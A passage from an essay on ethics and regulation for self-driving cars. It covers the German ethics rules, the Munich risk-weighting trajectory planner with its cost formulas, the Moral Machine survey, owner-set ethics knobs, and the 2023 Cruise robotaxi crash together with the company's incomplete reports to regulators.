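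The opposite view is that the Act settles only liability. The insurer pays whether or not anyone did wrong, so its payment doesn't show that anyone is to blame. The minister can fine a company for an infraction by comparing the car with an imaginary driver whose state of mind is irrelevant. If the company tested the car thoroughly, watched its performance and had no warning that it would misjudge this cyclist, the Act establishes whom she can claim from, but it doesn't make anyone guilty. The theory of meaningful human control requires an actual person who understands the system and accepts moral responsibility for it. Regulations under the Act can require a company to nominate an individual, but that person is responsible for the information the company provides, not for how its cars drive.

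The second answer is right about blame, but the cases it leaves open are fairly rare and also happen with human drivers. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel may kill someone without being to blame, and most people accept that. The cyclist can reasonably demand an explanation, compensation and a repair, and the Act gives her a better chance of all three than the rules that now cover London's robotaxis.

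A more serious gap is that the 2024 Act has no offense for companies equivalent to careless driving. In Britain, a driver who kills someone through ordinary carelessness commits a crime. But a company that tests its software too little, reports those tests truthfully and obtains authorization could cause a death and face only orders, penalties and the loss of its authorization under the Act. The general law on corporate manslaughter and workplace safety might cover the worst cases. The gap doesn't result from the unpredictability of learning machines, and Parliament could close it.

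## Weighing one person's risk against another's: the German rules and the Munich planner

Under Britain's 2024 Act, a named company must answer for a car's driving, but the Act does not settle how much room the car should leave a cyclist when a truck is coming the other way. Germany's transport minister had taken up questions of this kind in 2016 by appointing a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car company executives and a Catholic bishop. A few years later, engineers in Munich wrote software that calculates the risk to each person near a car and compares those risks before choosing a path.

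### What the commission allowed and forbade

Most of the 20 rules in the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) concern matters such as licensing, data and crash prevention. Under these rules, manufacturers should use every available technical means to prevent critical situations, and should program cars to drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users such as cyclists and pedestrians. A few rules cover crashes that happen despite these measures.

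In such a crash, human life has priority over property and animals. A car must hit a parked van or a dog if that prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that this rule could have bad results, because damage to property might mean an oil spill from a tanker or a power failure across a city. It adopted the rule anyway because cars can follow it with existing technology and it would probably reduce harm in most cases.

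The commission prohibits any distinction between people based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. A car that cannot avoid hitting one of two pedestrians may not spare the younger one because of their age.

The commission held that no standard program for a genuine dilemma, such as one life against another, can be ethically beyond question. Part of its reasoning comes from criminal law. A German driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others has acted unlawfully, but a court may find that he was not culpable. The court judges afterwards, knowing the particular circumstances, whereas a programmer has to write a general instruction before anyone is in danger. This is a good reason to distrust any neat formula. The programmer still has to decide, though, because a car with no special instruction for a dilemma will still do something,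 probably brake in its lane, and whoever is in that lane will bear the result.

The commission was least settled on how much the number of victims should matter. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, yet it also says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These statements look contradictory, but Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, defends the distinction in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The passengers on that plane are identifiable, whereas a programmer who writes a general rule to reduce casualties doesn't know who the victims will be.

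The commission compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. However, it requires the programming to reduce every road user's risk equally. Few rules would strictly meet this condition. If cars always steered toward the smaller group, people who usually walk in company would benefit more than people who usually walk alone, some of whom might even be worse off than before. The condition would be easier to meet if it required only that everyone's risk fall, but the commission did not put it that way.

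The commission also considered the case where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable to the commission, but its members could not fully agree on this and recommended further study.

In the commission's example, a car on a hillside road meets children playing and can avoid them only by going over the cliff. The commission says that nobody may impose on a car's user a duty to die for others, but also that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who don't. These principles conflict in this case, and the commission does not explain which one prevails.

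### The clause in the 2021 law

Germany passed its law on autonomous driving in July 2021, drawing on the commission's work. Section 1e(2) of the amended Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of the importance of each, with human life as the highest priority. And if it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives further by personal characteristics.

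Parliament adopted the priority of life and the ban on weighing people by personal features, but not the sentence against offsetting victims against one another. Because the clause doesn't mention numbers, a manufacturer could argue that "reduce harm" permits a program that aims at fewer deaths, but the 2006 judgment gives the manufacturer reason to be careful.

The legal scholar Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, criticizes the law for this reluctance and thinks it falls short as a model for other countries. He argues that the European Convention on Human Rights, which obliges states to protect life, gives reducing harm a prominent place, potentially even where that means offsetting lives against each other. This is nearly the reverse of the commission's position, though both start from the value of each human life. The commission concludes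 that nobody may use one person's death as a means of saving others, while Kirchmair bases his argument on what a state owes to everyone whose life it could protect.

Neither the rules nor the law helps much with ordinary driving, where a car's actions affect the chance that somebody gets hurt, but usually nobody does.

### How the Munich planner estimates a risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that weighs one person's risk against another's. A trajectory is a path together with its timing, so passing a cyclist quickly and passing slowly along the same path are different trajectories. The planner generates many trajectories, estimates the risk each would impose on every road user, sorts them, and chooses the one with the lowest value on its cost function. It repeats this at every time step.

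The estimate has two parts, the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause. For the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user is likely to go. The prediction is a most likely path, with less likely positions spread around it in a two-dimensional normal distribution. The planner uses this distribution and the sizes of the car and the other road user to calculate the chance of a collision at each moment. It ignores other sources of uncertainty, such as errors in detecting people or in controlling the car.

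Harm is a number from 0 to 1. The planner calculates it from the sudden change in velocity that a collision would cause. For a road user A who collides with B:

```
Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c_0 − c_1 Δv − c_area))
```

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. The constants c_0, c_1 and c_area come from American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. H corresponds to the probability of at least a serious injury on the medical scale that crash researchers use.

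Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car runs into a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with his bicycle. Both are traveling in the same direction, the car at 14 meters per second (about 50 km/h) and the cyclist at 5, so the difference in speed is 9 meters per second. The collision changes the cyclist's velocity by about 8.5 meters per second and the car's by about 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues also fitted separate constants for people with and without a vehicle around them, so the estimate reflects both the cyclist's low mass and his lack of a surrounding vehicle.

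The harm model contains no age, gender or other personal feature, which fits the German rules. This makes it somewhat less accurate, because an 80-year-old is more likely to die in a given collision than a 30-year-old.

A person's risk at any moment is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The planner uses the highest value along a trajectory as that person's risk for the whole trajectory. If the estimate is wrong, as a robotaxi's assessment of danger was after a collision in San Francisco in 2023, weighing the risks afterwards cannot correct it.

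### The cost of a trajectory

The planner sorts trajectories into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are trajectories that the car physically can't drive, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. The planner always chooses a trajectory from the highest level that contains any. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the risk limit with a car behind some cyclists. Overtaking them would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, so the car stays behind.

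Among valid trajectories, the total cost is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost, which represents slow progress. If no valid trajectory exists, only the risk cost counts. In the version of the paper that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022, the risk cost of a trajectory u combines four terms. With n for the number of road users, R for a person's risk and H for harm, they are:

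```
J_Risk(u) = w_B [J_B(u) − J_R(u)] + w_E J_E(u) + w_M J_M(u)

J_B(u) = Σ R_i(u) / n
J_E(u) = Σ |R_i(u) − R_j(u)| / (1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)),  over all pairs i, j
J_M(u) = (largest H_i(u))^γ,  with γ ≥ 1
J_R(u) = Σ r_i(u) R_i(u),  with r_i from 0 up to but not including 1
```

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each principle matters. J_B is the average risk, and minimizing it minimizes the total. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle. J_E is the average difference between two people's risks, so it penalizes inequality. J_M depends only on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however improbable. They take this maximin principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off person fares. Because J_M leaves out probability, it would otherwise outweigh the other terms, so the exponent γ reduces it.

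J_R subtracts part of the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. To find them, the planner calculates the area that each person could reach without breaking traffic rules, and someone who collides with the car outside that area may count as responsible. The planner also assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility because of their mass, whatever their drivers do. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that J_R will discourage people from stepping out in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop.

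This term is the most troubling of the four. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one who is running for his life, and that software can't be expected to tell them apart. A child who chases a ball into the road has also left the area where traffic rules allow her to be. Programmers could exempt children, but then the car would weigh people by age.

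The algebra also has a problem, because J_B is an average while J_R, as printed, is a sum. Geisslinger and colleagues say that giving the two terms the same weight ensures that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit, but the printed formula doesn't ensure this. With two road users, J_B counts half of each person's risk. If one of them has a responsibility of 0.6, these two terms together give his risk a weight of 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1, so they favour trajectories that endanger him more. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well would fix this, and is probably what Geisslinger and colleagues meant.

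### Two paths past a cyclist

A car with one rider can pass a cyclist on path A or path B. This invented example shows how the weights affect the choice, using risks far higher than on a real road to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Rider's risk | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Largest individual risk | 0.010 | 0.008 |

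A programmer who wants the lowest total risk must choose A, while one who wants to keep the largest individual risk as low as possible must choose B. A programmer who never thinks about the choice between these rules still makes it by writing a formula.

When the rules are blended, the choice of path depends on their weights. If only the average and inequality terms count, the weighted sum is 0.006 w_B + 0.008 w_E for path A and 0.0065 w_B + 0.003 w_E for path B. The car takes the path with the lower sum, which is B at equal weights and A only if w_B is more than ten times w_E.

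Penalizing inequality can also lead the planner to choose a path that is worse for everyone. If we add a path C on which the cyclist and the rider each have a risk of 0.009, both are in more danger there than on path B. At equal weights, the planner would still choose C, because C has no inequality to penalize and so scores 0.009 to B's 0.0095, where lower is better. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. The other terms might prevent it in a given case, but a safer design would reject any path that is worse for everyone than another available path.

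The maximin term is no substitute for limiting the largest individual risk. Suppose a collision would do the cyclist a harm of 0.5 on either path but is half as likely on B. If nobody else could suffer a greater harm, J_M is the same for both paths and favors neither.

Limiting the largest risk does not necessarily protect cyclists. On the hospital trip described earlier, the narrow pass had the lower total risk and the lower maximum risk, although it put most of the danger on the cyclist. An engineer who still wanted the wide pass would need another principle, such as counting the cyclist's risk double because the cyclist gains nothing from the trip.

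The German rules don't settle the matter. The commission tolerates programs that reduce the number of injuries, which favors A, but it also demands as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which favors B.

The maximum acceptable risk could decide which path the car takes. At a limit of 0.009, path A would be invalid and the car would take B. At 0.004, both paths would be invalid and the car would have to wait behind the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for this limit, although it may matter more than all the weights, since it determines how often the car imposes the danger at all.

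### Two thousand simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for testing planning software. Some scenarios were recorded from real traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. The researchers compared an ethical planner that used equal weights, a selfish one that minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk.

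Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The two planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The car's own risk was similar with the ethical planner and the selfish one, but the ethical planner significantly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the occupants' risk rose, though it was still the highest of any group because a collision hurts them more.

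The harm from collisions that occurred in the simulation gives weaker support, because the ethical and selfish planners produced similar totals for people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in their risk model and to the small number of accidents. That may be right, but the main result then depends on the planner's own estimates, and a planner should do well when it is tested on the same quantity it minimizes.

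The simulated road users also followed fixed courses and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test. Equal weights do not necessarily give the remaining terms equal influence, because J_M is a harm, which can be close to 1, while J_B and J_E are made of risks that are usually tiny. The influence of each term therefore depends on γ as well as on its weight.

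In 2023 the planner had run only in simulation, but TUM (2023) announced that the software would run on the street in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### How the danger looks from the other vehicle

A driver who overtakes through another driver's blind spot may know there is plenty of room, but the other driver doesn't know this and may swerve. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that planners should therefore estimate the risk from each road user's perspective, including how well that person can predict what the car will do.

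The Munich planner has three settings. The egoistic setting minimizes the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic setting minimizes it from everyone else's, and the collective setting minimizes the average of the two. The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest at merges and on an American highway. Each scenario was run seven times to cover the settings and three levels of uncertainty about the car's movements.

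Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by about 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result because it put the car in much more danger without consistently protecting other people better. The collective setting didn't always make the car more cautious. At a merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its course, and dropped back to a larger gap when they couldn't.

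The percentages alone don't prove that the exchange was worthwhile, because they have different baselines, and an 8 percent increase in a large risk can outweigh a 20 percent cut in a small one. But the collective setting did as well as the egoistic one or better on every measure of overall risk. A more serious limitation is that the researchers assigned the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. A real car would have to infer from outside whether a driver had noticed it, and methods for doing so are at an early stage. The simulated vehicles didn't react to the car here either.

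Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the Munich planner leaves out both this difference in uncertainty and the difference in how badly a collision would hurt each side. They are right about uncertainty, but their criticism about severity seems mistaken, because the Munich harm formula gives the cyclist and the car different changes in velocity. They also report other critics' objection that Geisslinger and colleagues took some ethical principles out of context, and that these principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Path C is an example of the principles opposing each other.

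In the cyclist example, the "collective" setting minimizes total risk rather than compromising between the rules. It would select path A, where the cyclist bears five times the rider's risk. The egoistic setting would also select A, and only the altruistic one would select B. A planner can reduce other people's average danger across hundreds of scenes and still place more of it on the weaker party in a particular scene.

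### Asking the public: the Moral Machine

Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights to come from a social consensus, and they planned to study which settings users prefer. The largest attempt to find out what people want automated cars to do in a crash is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors 13 scenes per session. In each scene, a car whose brakes had failed could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in nine respects, including whether they were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, young or old, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

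Edmond Awad and his colleagues analyzed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents also favored people of higher social status, and this preference was stronger in countries with greater economic inequality. The countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in a largely Asian cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in one that included much of Latin America.

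The public's preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German ban on weighing people by age. Awad and colleagues argue that officials need to know where their rules are unpopular, because people have to be willing to buy the cars and tolerate them on the roads. They don't claim that officials should always follow public opinion.

That is a sensible use of the survey, but there are good reasons not to go further. The respondents chose to visit the site, and young, educated men were overrepresented. Every scene forced a choice, so visitors who thought age should make no difference had no direct way to say so. A larger and better sample would fix some of these problems, but it would not answer the main objection, which is that homeless people have a claim to equal protection even if most people prefer to spare executives over them. Protecting people from such preferences is one reason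 to have constitutional rights.

The survey also asked about deaths that were certain to happen. It's hard to tell from a person's answer about five pedestrians and one passenger whether they would lower a cyclist's risk from 0.010 to 0.005 if that raised a rider's from 0.002 to 0.008. Knowing what the public thinks about such trade-offs would help anyone setting w_B and w_E. Researchers would have to ask about probabilities, which are hard to judge, so it would probably be better to show people a car passing at different distances.

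### A knob for the owner

Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor would leave the choice to the person in the car. *The Ethical Knob* (2017) describes a control that runs from altruistic, which favors people outside the car, through impartial to egoistic, which favors those inside. The manufacturer would have to supply the knob and make sure the car followed its setting. Part of their legal case is that courts may excuse a driver who saves himself at a stranger's expense in a sudden emergency, but a company that makes the same choice for its customers in advance, while in no danger itself, is harder to excuse. The knob would return the choice, and the responsibility for it, to the person whose life is at stake.

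The German commission also worried that even if a programmer finds the correct ethical answer, someone else is still deciding whether the rider lives. With a knob, a rider could choose to accept more danger so that a cyclist faces less.

A personal ethics setting would also respect the choice of a rider who puts himself first. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does best by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone on the road has a risk of 10 when all cars are impartial. Switching to a selfish setting lowers an owner's own risk by 1, but if everyone else switches, his risk rises by 3. His risk is then 9 if only he switches, 12 if everyone does, and 13 if everyone else does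 and he doesn't. Each owner therefore has a reason to switch, but when they all do, each has a risk of 12 instead of 10. A mandatory impartial setting would make them all safer.

This argument is strong among car owners, who expose one another to similar dangers, but it doesn't quite fit someone who only walks or cycles. That person has no knob, gains nothing from anyone's selfishness and ends up at 13. Owners should accept a common rule because it benefits them too, but they owe pedestrians and cyclists protection even if they get nothing in return.

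The knob would keep most of its appeal if it could only shift risk toward the rider. The law could set a minimum of protection for people outside the car, and an adult riding alone could choose to take on more risk than the law requires. No owner could gain by turning such a knob, so it would not start the race toward selfishness that Gogoll and Müller describe. It would still need limits, since a parent shouldn't be able to accept extra risk on behalf of the children in the back seat, and it makes little sense in a taxi that strangers share.

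### Programming in advance

Whether owners would be as selfish as Gogoll and Müller expect is partly a question of psychology. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch ran five experiments on it, reported in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). Participants faced a social dilemma on a computer, in which a choice such as running the car's air conditioning made the individual more comfortable but harmed the shared environment. Some decided as drivers, while others programmed an autonomous vehicle to act for them.

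People who programmed the vehicle cooperated more than people who drove it. De Melo and colleagues found that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about wider goals. They also report that the effect extends beyond vehicles.

This counts somewhat against the fear that every owner would choose the egoistic setting, and in favor of asking people for their preferences before a trip rather than during it. But someone who gives up some air conditioning for the common good may still refuse to accept any added risk of death. Past experience also influenced what the participants programmed, so owners who kept encountering selfish cars might well change their settings, and cooperation would then decline as Gogoll and Müller describe.

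Manufacturers would also be under pressure. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, which gives companies a reason to build such cars. A company that set its weights fairly could lose customers to one that didn't.

### What the law can fix

Kirchmair argues that the law should decide how cars behave in these situations, rather than private companies or individuals. The case is strongest for the minimum protection that people outside the car can count on, because a legislature represents them as well as the owner. They can also find out what a law says and campaign to change it.

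Lawmakers can weigh one person's risk against another's without writing cost functions. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that speed limits and rules on safe distances already contain a judgment about how much risk is acceptable in return for mobility. German traffic law requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 meters when overtaking a cyclist in town and 2 meters elsewhere. This rule isn't written in terms of Bayes or maximin, but it excludes many of the paths on which a cyclist would bear most of the danger, and police can check compliance by measuring the distance.

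A fixed distance is cruder than a planner that reacts to a wobbling cyclist or an oncoming truck, but the law can set a minimum distance and the planner can choose among the paths that comply. Regulators would then need to see the weights and the maximum acceptable risk that a company uses, and to test how its cars distribute risk in standard scenarios. Geisslinger and colleagues published their code, so anyone can run these checks on their planner.

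### Are the dilemmas too rare to matter?

Critics have long complained that the philosophy of automated cars is about crashes that hardly ever happen. As *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the objection, cars in routine operation are unlikely to face a stark choice between lives, and much more likely to face situations where the stakes are lower and the right course is unclear. The German commission added that no car in 2017 had the information to predict reliably what each possible crash would do to everyone involved, and a driver with time to compare two groups of victims would usually have had time to brake.

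This criticism of the Moral Machine's scenes is largely right, but engineers still have to weigh one person's danger against another's. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from IEAI, the Munich institute for AI ethics that funded the planner, explains why. A car constantly decides when to brake and how much distance to keep, and each decision exposes some road users to more risk than others.

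A small setting can have a large effect because a fleet repeats it so often. Suppose 10,000 cars each pass 20 cyclists a day, or 73 million passes a year. If setting the cars to drive slightly closer to cyclists raises the chance of a collision by one in a million per pass, the fleet will hit about 73 more cyclists a year. No single pass looks like a dilemma, and the engineer who chose the setting may have thought only about keeping clear of oncoming traffic.

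When slowing down would make everyone safer and remove the conflict, as it often would, the car should slow down. But slowing down also delays passengers, which is why the Munich planner includes a mobility term, and a car that accepted no risk at all could never drive. When the car is behind a cyclist on a long, winding road, somebody has to decide how much danger to the cyclist, who gets nothing from the trip, is justified to save a passenger a given number of minutes.

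Suryana and colleagues put a case of this kind to 18 experts on automated vehicles. A car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist traveling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is currently empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the lines, and the researchers propose that a car may depart from a traffic rule, within limits, with adequate justification. That flexibility could let the car give the cyclist a full lane's width, but it could also let the car overtake where neither of them can see what is coming. The experts' answer therefore doesn't set the maximum acceptable risk.

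Rare dilemmas still have some importance because the planner has no separate program for them. The weights that an engineer chose for ordinary overtaking also apply when every available path hurts someone. Dilemmas are therefore a useful test of the weights. If the weights would lead the car to run over a child because she had stepped outside the area where traffic rules allowed her to be, an engineer should know that before the car drives on public roads.

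## Judging danger after a collision: the Cruise crash in San Francisco

A planner like the one from Munich can protect a person only if the software has located that person. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, lost track of her and kept driving with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM).

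Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from two reviews that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The engineering firm Exponent studied what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied what the company told the authorities.

### Twelve seconds on Fifth Street

At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. Soon after the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault.

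The times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
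| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Falling |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again and drags her | Rises to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels and orders an immediate stop | |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet farther on | 0 |

The software never recognized that a person was under the car. It stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly said the next day that it was good the car had stopped then, since it could have driven on for up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to pull over, according to Quinn Emanuel.

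### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Even a quick driver who responded to the Nissan's collision would have needed 3.1 seconds to stop but had only 2.9.

Software can respond faster. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have stopped in time if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as the woman landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her about two seconds before she landed there. Yet Exponent says the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to that first collision, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

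Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting the woman. He is probably right, at least about a car with better foresight. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but when planning the robotaxi's course, it checked only whether either would get in the way. A driver who sees someone standing in front of a moving car in the next lane has a reason to slow down before that car hits anyone.

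### Why the car pulled over

A minimal-risk maneuver is supposed to leave a car where it is least likely to cause further harm. Cruise's cars performed one after certain malfunctions and after some collisions. The response to a malfunction depended on how well the car could still drive. A car with a minor fault could finish its shift, one with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that had completely lost its main driving functions stopped quickly in its lane.

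Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane, if the car can still drive. Other drivers may hit a stopped car or swerve around it, and it can delay an ambulance. Human drivers also move their cars out of traffic after a minor scrape. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way, and Cruise's software had not detected the woman underneath.

After a collision, the software estimated its severity partly from which part of the car was hit. It determined this from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, had a view of only one of the woman's legs, raised and bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Cruise's rules called for the car to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal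 one.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even under the rule for a side impact. It moved because its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, it might have stayed still despite the first mistake.

The software had also stopped consistently classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the pull-over, because after a collision it treated everything other than a vehicle as if it were a person. Cruise's engineers had chosen this rule as a precaution, but the software was wrong about where she was.

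### What an attentive driver would have known

According to Exponent, an alert and attentive driver would have been aware of an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver would probably have seen a woman fall in front of the car, felt the car run over something and noticed that she was no longer in view. The driver could then easily have worked out that she was under the car.

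The robotaxi's sensors had picked up much of the same evidence, but Koopman writes that the car in essence forgot her. Running over her triggered the anti-lock brakes, and her body's resistance later triggered the traction control. One camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

This comparison assumes that the driver is decent as well as attentive. The Nissan's driver had hit her first and left anyway.

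### A sensible rule and a false picture

Risk is probability times harm, so software that assigns zero probability to a person being under the car also calculates zero risk to that person from pulling over. Giving that risk more weight leaves it at zero. The car would therefore have pulled over whether its programmer wanted to minimize total risk, protect the worst-off person or consider only the passengers.

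It would have helped if the software had handled its uncertainty better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it had allowed a 1-in-100 chance that the woman was under the car, in which case moving would cause her harm of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pulling over would then carry a risk to her of 0.008. Suppose also that staying put carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of another vehicle hitting the robotaxi and causing harm of 0.3, a risk of 0.0003. Pulling over would be more than 25 times as dangerous, even without giving extra weight to pedestrians.

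A fixed rule could achieve the same result more simply. Koopman suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, a car could wait for remote confirmation before it moves. On October 2, the robotaxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second before it started again. Cruise later told regulators that its remote assistance staff were connected at the time but that the car had started moving again on its own. The staff gave their first input after the car had made its final stop.

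When someone may be under the car, waiting is worth blocking a lane for a few minutes, although a remote worker can be wrong, as the agent in Austin was. Cruise accepted part of this reasoning in its November 2023 recall of 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes the company as saying the defect made the car pull over when it should have remained stationary. Cruise said its new software would have kept the car still on October 2.

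### What Cruise told the regulators

Three minutes after the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second video that didn't show the pedestrian being dragged, according to The Autopian's account of Quinn Emanuel's timeline. The police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of the video.

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan, and Cruise's managers focused on correcting them. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues in an online chat that the car had apparently moved with the woman beneath it. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, but the press team kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her.

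Later that morning, Cruise briefed NHTSA and then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed its driverless cars. According to notes from the preparations for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer thought the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". The staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then wait for questions. But the engineer playing the video had a poor internet connection. NHTSA's officials did not see all of it clearly, and Cruise and the DMV disagree about what the DMV's officials saw. Nobody from Cruise told either agency about the dragging. That afternoon, the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, and they asked why the car had moved again.

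Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But its written report left out the dragging, although NHTSA had asked in its instructions for details of what happened after the crash. A week later, a paralegal filed a second report, which no lawyer had reviewed, stating that there were no updates. Cruise did not report in writing that the car had pulled the woman forward until its third report, which it filed in November after GM had pressed for a fuller account.

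By then the DMV had heard about the dragging from another agency. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it, so Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had briefed the DMV candidly.

### The penalties and the question of intent

Within days, Cruise paused driverless operations in every city. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine in California over its omissions and offered to pay $75,000 instead (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024, NHTSA separately fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

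Federal prosecutors brought a criminal case against Cruise in November 2024. Their announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, says the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

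Ten months before that admission, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. That conclusion calls for caution because the firm was working for Cruise and had interviewed none of the regulators. But the firm also had a good argument, since a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video within hours. The criminal charge concerned only the written report, not the whole day's briefings, and a company that settles a case may admit more than prosecutors could have proved at trial. What particular employees intended therefore remains uncertain, but several of them recognized how important the dragging was, and the first two written reports left it out.

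### Who holds the evidence

After an ordinary crash, investigators can question the driver, who may lie or misremember, and compare the answers with witnesses' accounts and marks on the road. The Cruise crash also left independent evidence at the scene, where a contractor found blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. But no bystander could have known that the software had recorded a side impact or that its map was wrong. Investigators needed the car's records, which Cruise held, to establish this.

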